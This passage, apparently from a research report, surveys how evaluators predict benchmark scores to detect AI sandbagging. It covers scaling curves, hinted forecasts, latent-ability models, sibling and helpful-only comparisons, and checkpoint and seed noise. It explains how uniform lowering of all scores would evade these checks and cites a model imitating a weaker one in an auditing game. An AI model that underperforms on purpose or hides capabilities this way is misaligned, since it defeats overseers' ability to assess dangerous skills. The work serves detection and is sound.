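Near-zero scores can hide steady improvement. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) reports success rates on two HumanEval problems, measured by sampling many answers to each. On the easier problem, the rate rose from 0.4% for a 30-million-parameter model to 80% for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. On the harder problem, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the next three succeeded 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of the time. A test with one attempt per problem would probably record all six as failures, even though the rate roughly tripled and then quadrupled over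 the last three sizes.

Measuring such low rates takes a great many attempts. A cheaper alternative, which van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) propose in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, is to make the problems easier by controlled amounts. They tried three kinds of hint: showing the model the first part of a worked solution, showing the whole solution with some of its words masked, and letting a stronger model influence each token of the answer. The hint level H is zero for the original test and rises with the amount of help. They then fitted all the scores with a single formula:

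accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is now the logarithm of compute, F is a minimum score, and B and A are the lower and upper limits of the sigmoid. The formula adds the effects of compute and hints, so a given amount of help has the same effect as a given increase in compute. Small models that fail the original test but solve easier versions of it can therefore show where the sigmoid will start to rise. Setting H to zero and C to the logarithm of the large model's compute gives the expected score on the original test.

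The researchers tried this on Delphi with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations and forecast the score of the 10²³ model, whose loss the Delphi team had predicted to within 0.2%. That model solved 25.9% of the problems, and the hinted forecast came within 3 points. A standard sigmoid fitted to the same models' ordinary scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² operations reduced the error to 12 points.

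An expected score that is too low can hide underperformance. The standard curve predicted a score of roughly 13% for a model that could solve 26% of the problems. If the model had deliberately solved only half of those, its score would have matched the prediction.

Predicting loss from compute, and then the score from loss, didn't solve the problem. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted both stages to the small Delphi models, the forecast stayed near zero and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. The Delphi team had avoided this by fitting the second stage to stronger models from other developers. That works only if better public models than the one being tested already exist, so a developer training the most capable model yet can't do it.

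Across Delphi and several families of released models, on GSM8K and two harder tests, hinted forecasts had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard method. Part of that accuracy came from errors that cancelled. On Delphi, one of the two simpler kinds of hint gave forecasts that were much too high and the other much too low, so their average was close. These errors may not cancel on another benchmark. The Delphi forecasts that used a stronger model had a mean error of 3.3 points with repeated training runs and 10.2 with only the original run at each level of compute.

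Using hints requires a correct worked solution to every problem, and van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method only on questions with a single answer to submit. They suggest extending it to agent tasks by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it. They did not try the method on safety evaluations.

### Innocent departures from the curve

On some tests, larger models score lower than smaller ones even when every model performs as well as it can. This is called inverse scaling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such task, Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking given the odds. In the worked examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The question then describes a good bet that lost or a bad one that won. A model that has learned from the examples to judge a bet by its outcome will answer incorrectly, and larger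 models can be better at picking up this misleading pattern.

On this task, OpenAI's earlier models got worse with scale, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Researchers call this pattern U-shaped scaling. An evaluator who fitted a curve to the earlier models would have expected a low score from GPT-4, while one who assumed that scores always rise with scale would have flagged the models at the bottom of the U as underperforming. In either case, the evaluator could not have inferred anything about a model's effort from the gap between its predicted and actual scores.

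Forecasts have larger errors when scores rise suddenly. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a standard sigmoid to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition, to forecast the score of the 32-billion-parameter model. The small models' scores were so close to zero that they barely constrained the curve, which predicted nearly 100%. The real score was 12%. An evaluator who trusted the forecast would have wrongly concluded that the model was underperforming by about 88 points. The hinted forecast from the same two small models missed by 3 points.

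Scores are harder to predict near the top of a benchmark, where they saturate. If successive models score 74%, 82% and 90%, a straight line gives 98% for the next, but progress usually slows as only the hardest problems remain. A sigmoid allows for the slowdown but can still level off at the wrong score. If 6% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 94%, and a curve that levels off at 100% will eventually make every strong model appear to be underperforming. The formula for hinted scores avoids this by estimating the ceiling, A, from the data, but the estimate will be rough when few models score near the top.

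An evaluator can reduce these false alarms by checking whether comparable models show the same shape and how far off past forecasts for that test were. A prediction interval based on the average error from smoother benchmarks would be too narrow.

### Why compute is a weaker guide to current models

The early forecasts were easier to make because post-training changed scores less. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so nearly all of that ability came from pretraining. Developers now use far more compute for RL, as xAI did with Grok 4, and counting only pretraining compute leaves this out. Adding the two together assumes that an operation used for RL improves every test score as much as one used for pretraining, which is unlikely when the RL concentrates on skills such as coding and mathematics.

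Training compute doesn't always increase from one model to the next. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A curve based on compute alone would therefore predict a lower score for GPT-5. Better training methods could raise the newer model's score enough to hide a real shortfall.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used several thousand model results to estimate the highest scores that developers typically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and the post-training methods of the time. This limit was fairly stable over time on most kinds of task but kept rising in mathematical reasoning, so a curve fitted to older models would put the limit too low there. Most models fall below the limit by construction,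 so an evaluator who treated it as the expected score would find shortfalls in almost every model.

Forecasts of RL's own results would help, but the hinted forecasts only partly fill the gap. For post-trained families, van Adrichem and colleagues measured scale by parameter count, so they compared finished models without separating the effect of RL from that of pretraining. They mention predicting how RL scales as a possible future use of their method. They also describe concurrent work by Yu and colleagues (2026), who ranked base models that almost never solve coding-agent tasks by giving them the beginning of a successful attempt. A ranking can show which base model is more promising before post-training, but it doesn't give a score from which to calculate a residual.

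Training compute also excludes inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. If the reference models had a large reasoning budget and the new model had a small one, the new model's score could fall below the curve for that reason alone. The evaluator needs to give all the models the same budget or fit a separate curve for each budget.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, also makes compute a less reliable predictor of scores. The smaller model benefits from the compute used to train the stronger one, but its own total doesn't include that compute, so distilled models tend to score higher than their compute suggests. If many of the reference models are distilled, the curve will predict too high a score for a model trained without distillation.

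Data quality causes similar differences between companies. Maia Polo and colleagues note that benchmark scores often vary significantly between model families with comparable compute. Their formula gives each family an efficiency term that accounts for hidden factors such as data quality and post-training. Estimating that term requires at least one other model from the family. Comparable models like these can also be used to set an expected score even when compute is unknown.

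Outsiders often don't know how much compute was used to train a model. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, and its published scaling charts set GPT-4's compute to 1 and show the other models as fractions of it. Readers could see that the forecast worked but couldn't place another company's model on the curve. For closed models released in 2026, independent evaluators still lack official compute figures and have to use estimates.

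Errors in those estimates matter on the steep part of the curve. Suppose a score rises from 50% to 70% when compute increases tenfold, and an outsider calculates an expected score of 70% for a new model. If the model used a third of the estimated compute, the same curve gives 61%, and if it used three times the estimate, the curve gives 78%. A threefold overestimate of compute would therefore account for nine points of the ten-point shortfall in the programming example, even if the curve were exact.

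The published scores outsiders fit their curves to are uncertain too. In *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) collected results for 72 models from papers, technical reports and leaderboards. They found that reported scores for the same model on the same task typically varied by up to 10 points, often because of differences in prompts, model versions or the number of test items. If an outsider takes the reference scores from one source and the new model's score from another, the new model could fall below the curve even if it isn't underperforming.

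Developers can avoid several of these problems because they know their own compute and data and can test every model with the same harness (the software that runs and scores the test). The most accurate forecasts in the table below come from ladders built for forecasting. The errors are not directly comparable because some are for predicted loss and others for predicted accuracy, and the tests differ in difficulty.

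| Study | What it predicted | Compute gap or method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4's loss on internal code | At least 10,000 times less compute | Reported as highly accurate, no figure |
| OpenAI | GPT-4's pass rate on groups of HumanEval problems | At least 1,000 times less compute | No figure; GPT-4 below forecast on the easiest group |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Accuracy of two OLMo 2 models on eight tests | Ladder used 3.2% and 1.3% of the targets' compute | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average; over 30 in one step |
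| Marin Community | Loss of the largest Delphi model | 300 times less compute | Within 0.2% |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | GSM8K accuracy of the largest Delphi model | 1,000 times the compute of the largest fitted model | 13 points with a standard curve; within 3 with hints |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Accuracy of the largest model in several families | Smaller models in the same family | Median of 21 points with a standard curve; 4.3 with hints |
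| Lourie and colleagues | Whether 46 tasks scale regularly | Re-analysis of earlier results | Regular on 39% of tasks |

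## Predicting a score from comparable models

An outsider who doesn't know a model's training compute can still predict one of its scores from its others, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most. Epoch AI measured how similarly 17 benchmarks rank the same models. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two from different categories. Across all pairs it was 0.73, so one benchmark's ranking accounts for only about half of the variation in another's. A dozen other tests together can give a good prediction, though any one of them alone would give a poor one.

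### From many scores to a few abilities

Researchers who make such predictions usually assume that a few latent abilities underlie all the scores. These abilities can't be measured directly, so statisticians infer them from the pattern of results. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the version of this approach that several later methods build on.

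They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models. One sum, in effect an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a sum that emphasises mathematics and coding, and another that mainly reflects programming, brought the total to about 97%. Ruan and colleagues treat these three sums as a model's abilities, S₁, S₂ and S₃. The expected score on some further test is then

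expected score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the compute curves. The evaluator estimates α and the three β values from models that have already taken the test. After that, the evaluator needs only the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks.

Compute comes in through a separate equation, which an evaluator can leave out:

S = θ log C + ν

C is training compute, and each family has its own θ and ν. In families whose members had similar training, general ability followed this line closely, with R² above 0.9. Since the score prediction doesn't use C, it also works for closed models.

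Ruan and colleagues tested their formulas on four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, meaning that scores seemed to jump suddenly at a certain scale. They fitted the formulas to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 larger models. Their predictions had a much lower mean squared error than predictions based on training compute. The formulas, which they had registered in May 2024, also gave accurate predictions for models released later, including Llama 3.1 405B.

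They also predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks from models with much lower scores. These predictions relied heavily on HumanEval scores, so a model that deliberately underperformed on HumanEval would also lower its predicted score on agent tasks.

For the same reason, an evaluator should leave the suspect test and any test that closely resembles it out of the ability estimate. Ruan and colleagues left out GSM8K when they predicted arithmetic scores, because including it would have made the prediction task too easy. When an evaluator is looking for dips, including a lowered score would also lower the expected score used for comparison.

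The method takes fairly little work to apply to a new test. Predictions based on twelve well-chosen reference models were about as accurate as those based on all 47, so an evaluator who writes a new test of a dangerous skill could get a usable formula by running it on a dozen existing models.

### Adding the family

An evaluator can also estimate a model's abilities from its relatives instead of from its own scores. In Sloth, Maia Polo and colleagues calculate each skill from the model's number of parameters, s, and number of training tokens, t:

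skill = α + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ log s log t

expected score = γ + (1 − γ) × σ(λ · skills + b)

The β values are the same for every family, while α is the family's own efficiency term. In the second line, γ is the score from guessing, b reflects how easy the benchmark is, and λ gives each skill's weight on that benchmark.

Sharing the slopes greatly reduces the data Sloth needs. Maia Polo and colleagues used data on 30 families and 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. For a dataset of that size, Sloth with three skills has 159 parameters to estimate, compared with 396 for a model that gives each family a separate intercept on every benchmark. In their main test, they showed Sloth only the smallest model in a family and predicted the scores of its larger siblings. The average absolute error was similar to or lower than that of a version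 that fitted each benchmark separately.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, used nearly the same equations but added prediction intervals. They treat the family term as a random draw from a normal distribution, and they treat the score itself as random too:

score ~ Beta(φμ, φ(1 − μ)), with variance μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ)

Here μ is the expected score, and φ describes how closely scores on that benchmark cluster around it. For an expected score of 70%, a φ of 100 gives a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and a φ of 20 gives 10 points. A ten-point shortfall would therefore be a clear dip on a benchmark with a φ of 100 but ordinary on one with a φ of 20.

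Cai and colleagues fitted this model to 285 language models from 170 families, using the same 12 benchmarks, and found that four skills were enough: mathematics, instruction following, common-sense reasoning, and logical or linguistic reasoning. They calculated 95% intervals for the scores of held-out models such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B, whose smaller siblings were in the data. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual score. Most were narrow, but those for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (reasoning about short narratives) were wide.

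Most of the width came from the natural scatter of scores around the expected value, so adding more reference models would reduce it only slightly. This is a problem for evaluators of dangerous capabilities, because GPQA is probably the benchmark, out of the 12, most similar to the expert science questions they ask.

Both methods need a model's size and number of training tokens. Outsiders often lack these figures for closed models, so they have to rely on Ruan and colleagues' approach or on direct comparisons.

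### Why narrow tests are harder to predict

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, examined what remains of a benchmark score once general ability is taken away. They analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on six benchmarks, and gave each model one general ability, g, plus a specific ability, s, for each benchmark:

chance of a correct answer = σ(a₀g + a₁s − b)

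Here b is the question's difficulty, and a₀ and a₁ are how much the question depends on each ability. The researchers estimated how each ability changed with the logarithm of model size, adjusting for the type of post-training and for who submitted the model. They calculated each slope's reliability as β²/(β² + τ²), where β is the slope and τ² is how much it varied. A reliability near 1 means that size had a consistent effect.

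The reliability was 0.97 for general ability. For the benchmark-specific abilities, it ranged from 0.05 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles, to 0.57 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. MMLU-Pro was also the only benchmark whose specific ability rose much with model size. On the others, larger models did better almost entirely because their general ability was higher.

Post-training had larger effects on some of these specific abilities, and in different directions. Models tuned to follow instructions in a chat format were 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but 1.03 units lower on the one specific to MuSR. The MuSR estimate was less reliable (0.47, compared with 0.99 for IFEval). Models on the leaderboard also differ in many other ways, so these patterns don't prove that instruction tuning caused the lower scores.

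Differences in domain-specific ability make a low score on one narrow test harder to interpret. Suppose a model does well on most benchmarks but poorly on a virology test. It may have high general ability but low virology-specific ability, perhaps because its developer filtered biology papers out of the training data. Neither the model's size nor its other scores would have predicted this. To judge whether the low score is unusual, the evaluator needs enough reference models to know how much virology-specific ability normally varies among models of similar general ability.

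Using several tests of the same skill makes it easier to judge whether a model is underperforming. If the model does well on two virology tests and badly on a third, a lack of virology knowledge is not a good explanation for the low score, though the third test might be faulty or measure something slightly different. But low scores on all three could mean either that the model doesn't know virology or that it is hiding what it knows.

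### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI reduces a model's abilities to a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* explains, the index combines 39 benchmarks, whose scores mostly vary along one general dimension. The calculation, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. It assigns a capability, C, to each model and a difficulty, D, to each benchmark. Benchmarks also differ in slope, a, so the expected score is

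expected score = σ(a(C − D))

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has an arbitrary scale, which Epoch AI set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI score. Epoch AI also publishes its fitted curves for individual benchmarks, from which an evaluator can read the expected score of any model with a known ECI.

The ranking of models doesn't seem to depend much on the choice of data or formula. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from AI agents, uses a simpler formula in which all benchmarks have the same slope, and reports a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI across 74 models.

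Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155. This model does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. On a hypothetical mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the general index would predict a score of 62%, but the model would score 73%, a residual of +11 points.

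Residuals show that developers have specialities. Epoch AI calls what remains after removing general capability "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models stand out. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have done better at software engineering than their general ECI predicted, and worse at mathematics. An evaluator who knew only the general trend might have suspected them of holding back on mathematics. The long history of such results makes different training priorities a much more likely explanation.

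The gap in mathematics may be closing. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both have a Math ECI within one point of their general ECI, which would be about two percentage points on the imaginary benchmark. If a later Claude model fell well short at mathematics again, the evaluator would have to decide whether to compare it with the older models or with these two.

The way Epoch AI builds the index limits how well it can reveal underperformance. When a model has several results on one benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, the index uses the highest, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities. This is sensible for measuring capability, but if a model held back in only some of the settings, the index would leave out the lower scores. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also warns that specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in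 their field. Epoch AI scales each domain's index to the same level as the general one, so if every recent model had held back on cybersecurity tests to a similar degree, the scaling would remove most of the evidence.

### Comparing a model with its siblings

An evaluator can give the same test to one or two siblings instead of fitting a formula to dozens of models. This needs no compute figures. A close sibling also rules out many ordinary differences as explanations for a gap in scores, though which explanations remain depends on the sibling.

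Models released together in several sizes usually share most of their data and architecture, and the larger ones usually score higher. When a larger model scores lower, the cause may be inverse scaling, different post-training, or distillation that made the smaller model unusually strong. The larger model may also have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which the smaller model might not have been able to do.

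Equal scores from a large and a small model are harder to judge, because some skills improve faster with size than others. Cai and colleagues estimated a coefficient on the logarithm of model size of 0.84 for common-sense reasoning but only 0.19 for instruction following. Equal scores on an instruction-following test therefore need little explanation, but if the models score equally on a skill that normally improves with size, the evaluator should investigate further and consider whether the larger model is imitating a weaker one, as Cedar did in the UK AISI auditing game.

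An earlier model from the same developer is the best guide to that developer's strengths and weaknesses. If Claude models have usually been weak at mathematics, the previous one's score will reflect that, while an average across all companies' models will not. But a developer may change the data, size, post-training and refusal policy between releases, and any of these changes could lower the score, as could prompts that evaluators wrote to suit the older model. Rerunning the older model with the current harness removes differences in software and scoring, and lets the evaluator compare the two models item by item.

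The evaluator also has to decide how much progress to expect. A new release that scores the same as the old one on one test but ten points higher on every other test has fallen short on that one, even though its score hasn't declined. Latent-ability models can help by converting the improvement on the other tests into an expected score on that one.

Some developers train a version of a model that answers harmful requests, often called a helpful-only model, so that evaluators can measure dangerous skills. It shares its pretraining with the released model and often much of its post-training. Suppose the helpful-only model solves 70% of a set of virology problems and the released model solves 60%. A gap in the pretraining data is unlikely to explain the difference, because both models would have it. Refusals are the obvious explanation, including partial ones in which the model answers but leaves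 out important details. Safety training might also have damaged the skill, or the released model might be sandbagging.

If a model and its helpful-only version score equally, ordinary refusals are unlikely to explain a shortfall. They remain possible, because a helpful-only model may still plan to leave out details, as the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes did on the influenza test. Equal scores are also little evidence against strategic sandbagging if the tendency to sandbag arose in training that both versions shared. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because developers seldom release helpful-only models.

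Evidence from open models suggests how much versions with the same pretraining can differ for ordinary reasons. Cai and colleagues found that the Yi-1.5 chat models were clearly better than their base models at following instructions but differed little in other skills. Maia Polo and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved reasoning in some model families and reduced it in others. A modest drop in reasoning after instruction tuning is therefore not unusual, but a large drop confined to one dangerous skill would be harder to attribute to the tuning.

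### Selective and uniform lowering

Comparisons with other models can reveal a model that lowers its scores on some tests and not on others, but they can hardly detect one that lowers all its scores together.

Suppose an evaluator has used reference models to establish the difficulty, D, of four tests: −1 for general knowledge, 0 for programming, 0.5 for mathematics and 1 for virology. All four have the same slope, so a model with ability A has an expected score of σ(A − D). A new model has a true ability of 1. The evaluator, who doesn't know this, estimates its ability from the first three tests and uses the estimate to predict the virology score.

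| | Full effort | Selective lowering | Uniform lowering |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88% | 88% | 73% |
| Programming | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Mathematics | 62% | 62% | 38% |
| Virology | 50% | 30% | 27% |
| Ability estimated from the first three tests | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected virology score | 50% | 50% | 27% |
| Virology residual | 0 | −20 points | 0 |

If only the virology score is lowered, the other three scores still give an ability estimate of 1, and the virology score is 20 points below the expected score. If the evaluator had included virology in the ability estimate, the expected score would have dropped to 45% and the gap would have shrunk to 15 points.

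With uniform lowering, the model performs on every test like one with an ability of 0. It hides more of its virology skill, 23 points instead of 20, but the residual is zero because all four scores are exactly what an honest, weaker model would produce. Adding more benchmarks wouldn't help if the model lowered those scores in the same way.

A cruder strategy would work almost as well. If the model deliberately scored 20 percentage points lower on each test, its scores would be 68%, 53%, 42% and 30%. The evaluator would estimate an ability of about 0 and expect 27% on virology, so the model's 30% would look three points better than expected. Its general-knowledge score would look about five points low, which is within the error of most predictions.

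To detect uniform lowering, the evaluator needs a reference that doesn't depend on the suspect model's own scores, such as training compute or Sloth's combination of model size and a smaller sibling. If the sibling did its best, the suspect model would fall short of Sloth's prediction on all four tests. But so would a model whose training had gone badly, and the evaluator would have no unaffected test to help tell the two apart. Cai and colleagues also treat a fine-tuned model as a different family from its base model, because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict. If the suspect model is the only member of its family, the family term comes from its own scores, and uniform lowering looks the same as the developer getting less ability out of the same resources.

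Comparing the new model with the previous release may give false reassurance. If the previous release had an ability of −0.2, it would have scored 69%, 45%, 33% and 23% on the four tests. The new model would still beat those scores by four or five points each, even while lowering all of its own. An evaluator would see steady, modest progress, although the true gain in ability was six times the apparent gain.

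## Earlier checkpoints and repeated training runs

A model that lowers all its scores together can escape notice when evaluators compare it with other models. But if it started doing so partway through training, its earlier checkpoints will have scored higher. Two checkpoints of one model share an architecture and a parameter count, and the later one has trained on everything the earlier one saw. If a developer gives both the same items in the same harness, a lower score on the later one comes from either chance or the training between them. The developer can't detect the problem this way if the model was already holding back at the earlier checkpoint.

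The smallest drop in score an evaluator can detect depends on how much scores vary by chance. Training starts from random parameter values and takes the data in a random order. A number called the seed sets both, so a different seed produces a slightly different model. Scores also vary between neighbouring checkpoints, and between repeats of a test if the model samples its answers.

### Chance variation in pretraining

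Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the seed for their starting values, and tested 21 checkpoints of each (*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*). The standard deviation across seeds was below one point on 11 of 13 benchmarks. It was 1.1 points on HumanEval and 2.2 on COPA, a set of 100 questions about cause and effect.

All ten models were tested on the same items, so these figures exclude variation from the choice of items. An evaluator who used the ordinary sampling interval instead (±8.3 points for COPA) would miss drops that are large compared with the variation between repeated runs.

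Few developers can afford to pretrain a large model ten times. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose a substitute that needs only one run:

relative noise = standard deviation of the last n checkpoint scores / their mean

To check this, they trained 20 models of about a billion parameters, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Relative noise correlated strongly with the variation from both sources (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Benchmarks that are noisy by one of these measures therefore tend to be noisy by the others, though the amounts may differ.

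The next table lists the seed variation that Madaan and colleagues measured and the relative noise that Heineman and colleagues found in the last 30 checkpoints of four OLMo 2 models. The first column of figures is in points. The others are percentages of the model's own score, so for a model that scores 50%, halving a percentage converts it to points.

| Benchmark | Seeds, 7B (points) | Checkpoints, 1.5B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
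|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| MMLU | 0.6 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.8 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.4 | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| HumanEval | 1.1 | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.2 | 25.0% | 6.9% | 7.6% | 4.0% |
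| MBPP (short programs) | – | 25.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| MATH-500 (500 of the MATH problems) | – | 53.9% | 16.8% | 14.6% | 8.9% |

The low variation between seeds on GSM8K and MATH is misleading, because Madaan and colleagues' models solved only 4.1% and 1.5% of those problems, so their scores could not vary much. On GSM8K, the variation is 10% of the score.

If two checkpoints are equally noisy, their scores must differ by about 2.8 standard deviations for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. For a 32-billion-parameter model that scores about 50%, the required gap is 0.4 points on HellaSwag, 5 on HumanEval and 12 on MATH-500. A ten-point fall on MATH-500 between two checkpoints would therefore not be significant, and for a 7-billion-parameter model the fall would have to exceed 23 points. These thresholds are slightly too high if the model was still improving over its last 30 checkpoints,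 because the standard deviation then includes real improvement as well as noise.

A test with more questions isn't always less noisy. Heineman and colleagues had a language model write a test of about 33,000 questions, and its scores were noisier from checkpoint to checkpoint than those on a 300-question sample of ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions. Averaging over checkpoints reduces noise more reliably. In *MaP* (2025), maths and code scores rose and fell sharply even late in pretraining, and merging 4 to 8 neighbouring checkpoints into one model made them much steadier. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, removed some benchmarks because they were too noisy to guide decisions.

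Standard deviations also hide the occasional run that goes wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent across seeds except in two of the ten 410-million-parameter models, where performance dropped suddenly and training loss spiked. A developer who finds a dip in performance should therefore check the training log for a loss spike.

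The faults were visible earlier in the parameters. The researchers summarised each checkpoint by statistics such as the size and variance of its weights, then fitted a statistical model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. Ordinary runs passed through the states in order, but the two faulty runs skipped one and fell back to another, and they departed from that order long before their scores got worse. This evidence doesn't depend on the model's answers, so it can support an innocent explanation for a dip. However, it couldn't be used to predict the final score reliably until at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps were complete.

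A normal training loss doesn't guarantee that every skill is normal. *ATMA* (2026) describes three runs of one design that ended with almost identical loss on short texts (between 2.813 and 2.816 nats). On texts of 256,000 tokens, their losses were 10.77, 9.90 and 4.07. The worst is about what a model would get by guessing at random among 48,000 tokens. The runs differed in hardware and in how they batched the data, and the researchers didn't find the cause. If they had seen only the loss on short texts and the failure on long ones, suspecting sandbagging might have seemed reasonable.

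### Chance variation after pretraining

The model in the earlier example solved 69% of the programming problems at its last checkpoint before post-training and 60% as a finished model. If the test is as noisy as HumanEval was for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, each score has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so the nine-point fall is 2.5 standard errors. Comparing the finished model with the average of its last 20 pretraining checkpoints instead raises this to 3.4. Neither calculation includes variation in post-training results.

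Results varied only modestly between repeated training runs in several recent studies. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which trained a small Gemma 4 model on its own outputs, found standard deviations of at most 1.2 points across three seeds. *PRIOR* (2026) applied RL to a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The standard deviation of the overall score was 0.2 points from one starting point and 1.1 from another, although it reached 3.4 on one benchmark of questions about scientific charts.

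Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned openly available models to reason in Greek, and for several weeks treated small differences in accuracy as effects of their training data. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured.

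Two of the runs agree and the other is far below them, which does not look like a normal distribution. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that training occasionally fails, perhaps in one run out of three, though three runs can't establish the rate. If they are right, an eight-point drop after this kind of fine-tuning is quite ordinary, and a developer who had trained only the first and third versions would have estimated the normal variation at a fraction of a point.

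Another seed change produced a result that looks even more like sandbagging. On a logic test with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown", changing the seed cut the share of true statements that one fine-tuned model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on the other two classes didn't change. The second model answered "unknown" instead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to a shift in the model's default answer, not to a loss of ability. An evaluator who saw only the second model would find a highly selective failure, with nothing in the training data to explain it.

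Sampling also adds noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on short mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs of the same model. The variation was largest on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 problems, so a single run on either gives almost no evidence about whether a dip is real. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME for scores averaged over 32 attempts per problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, during the development of Olmo 3, repeated GPQA runs of 14 models varied by about 1.5 points.

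Developers also tend to release the checkpoint that scored best, which makes its score a biased reference. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two RL runs in which nearby checkpoints scored at least 14 out of 19 on a quick test. Each released model had the highest score in its run. The highest score among ten equally good checkpoints will, on average, exceed their true level by about 1.5 standard deviations, or three points if the standard deviation is two points. A retest would probably give a lower score even if the model hadn't changed, so the evaluator should rerun the reference before calling the difference a dip.

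### Real falls with ordinary causes

A model can get worse as pretraining continues, even without any change in the data. In the PolyPythias runs, accuracy dropped between 10,000 and 100,000 steps at every size except the largest, and it dropped most in the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues link this to earlier findings that a very small model's internal representations have too few dimensions for the output layer. This explanation is unlikely to apply to a frontier model.

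Further training on one skill can damage another, which researchers call forgetting. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents tried to improve Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, in five fields. After one agent's training, the model's average score rose from 65.0% to 70.5% in code but fell from 65.3% to 58.7% in mathematics. Forgetting would produce this pattern, but the mathematics scores had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across three seeds, so the 6.7-point fall isn't statistically significant. Forgetting also isn't inevitable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that, after further training, general ability stayed within a few points of the original models in both Greek and English.

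Safety training may cause a similar loss, but its effect is hard to isolate because developers rarely publish scores from immediately before and after it. The equal average exam scores of GPT-4's base and post-trained versions don't rule out such a loss, because they reflect post-training as a whole and could hide a decline in a narrow skill.

New refusals have a more predictable effect. If a model solves 70% of a set of problems and then learns to refuse a tenth of them, regardless of difficulty, its score falls to 63%. Counting only the problems it attempts brings its score back to 70%. That correction doesn't work for partial refusals, because the scorer counts them as attempts.

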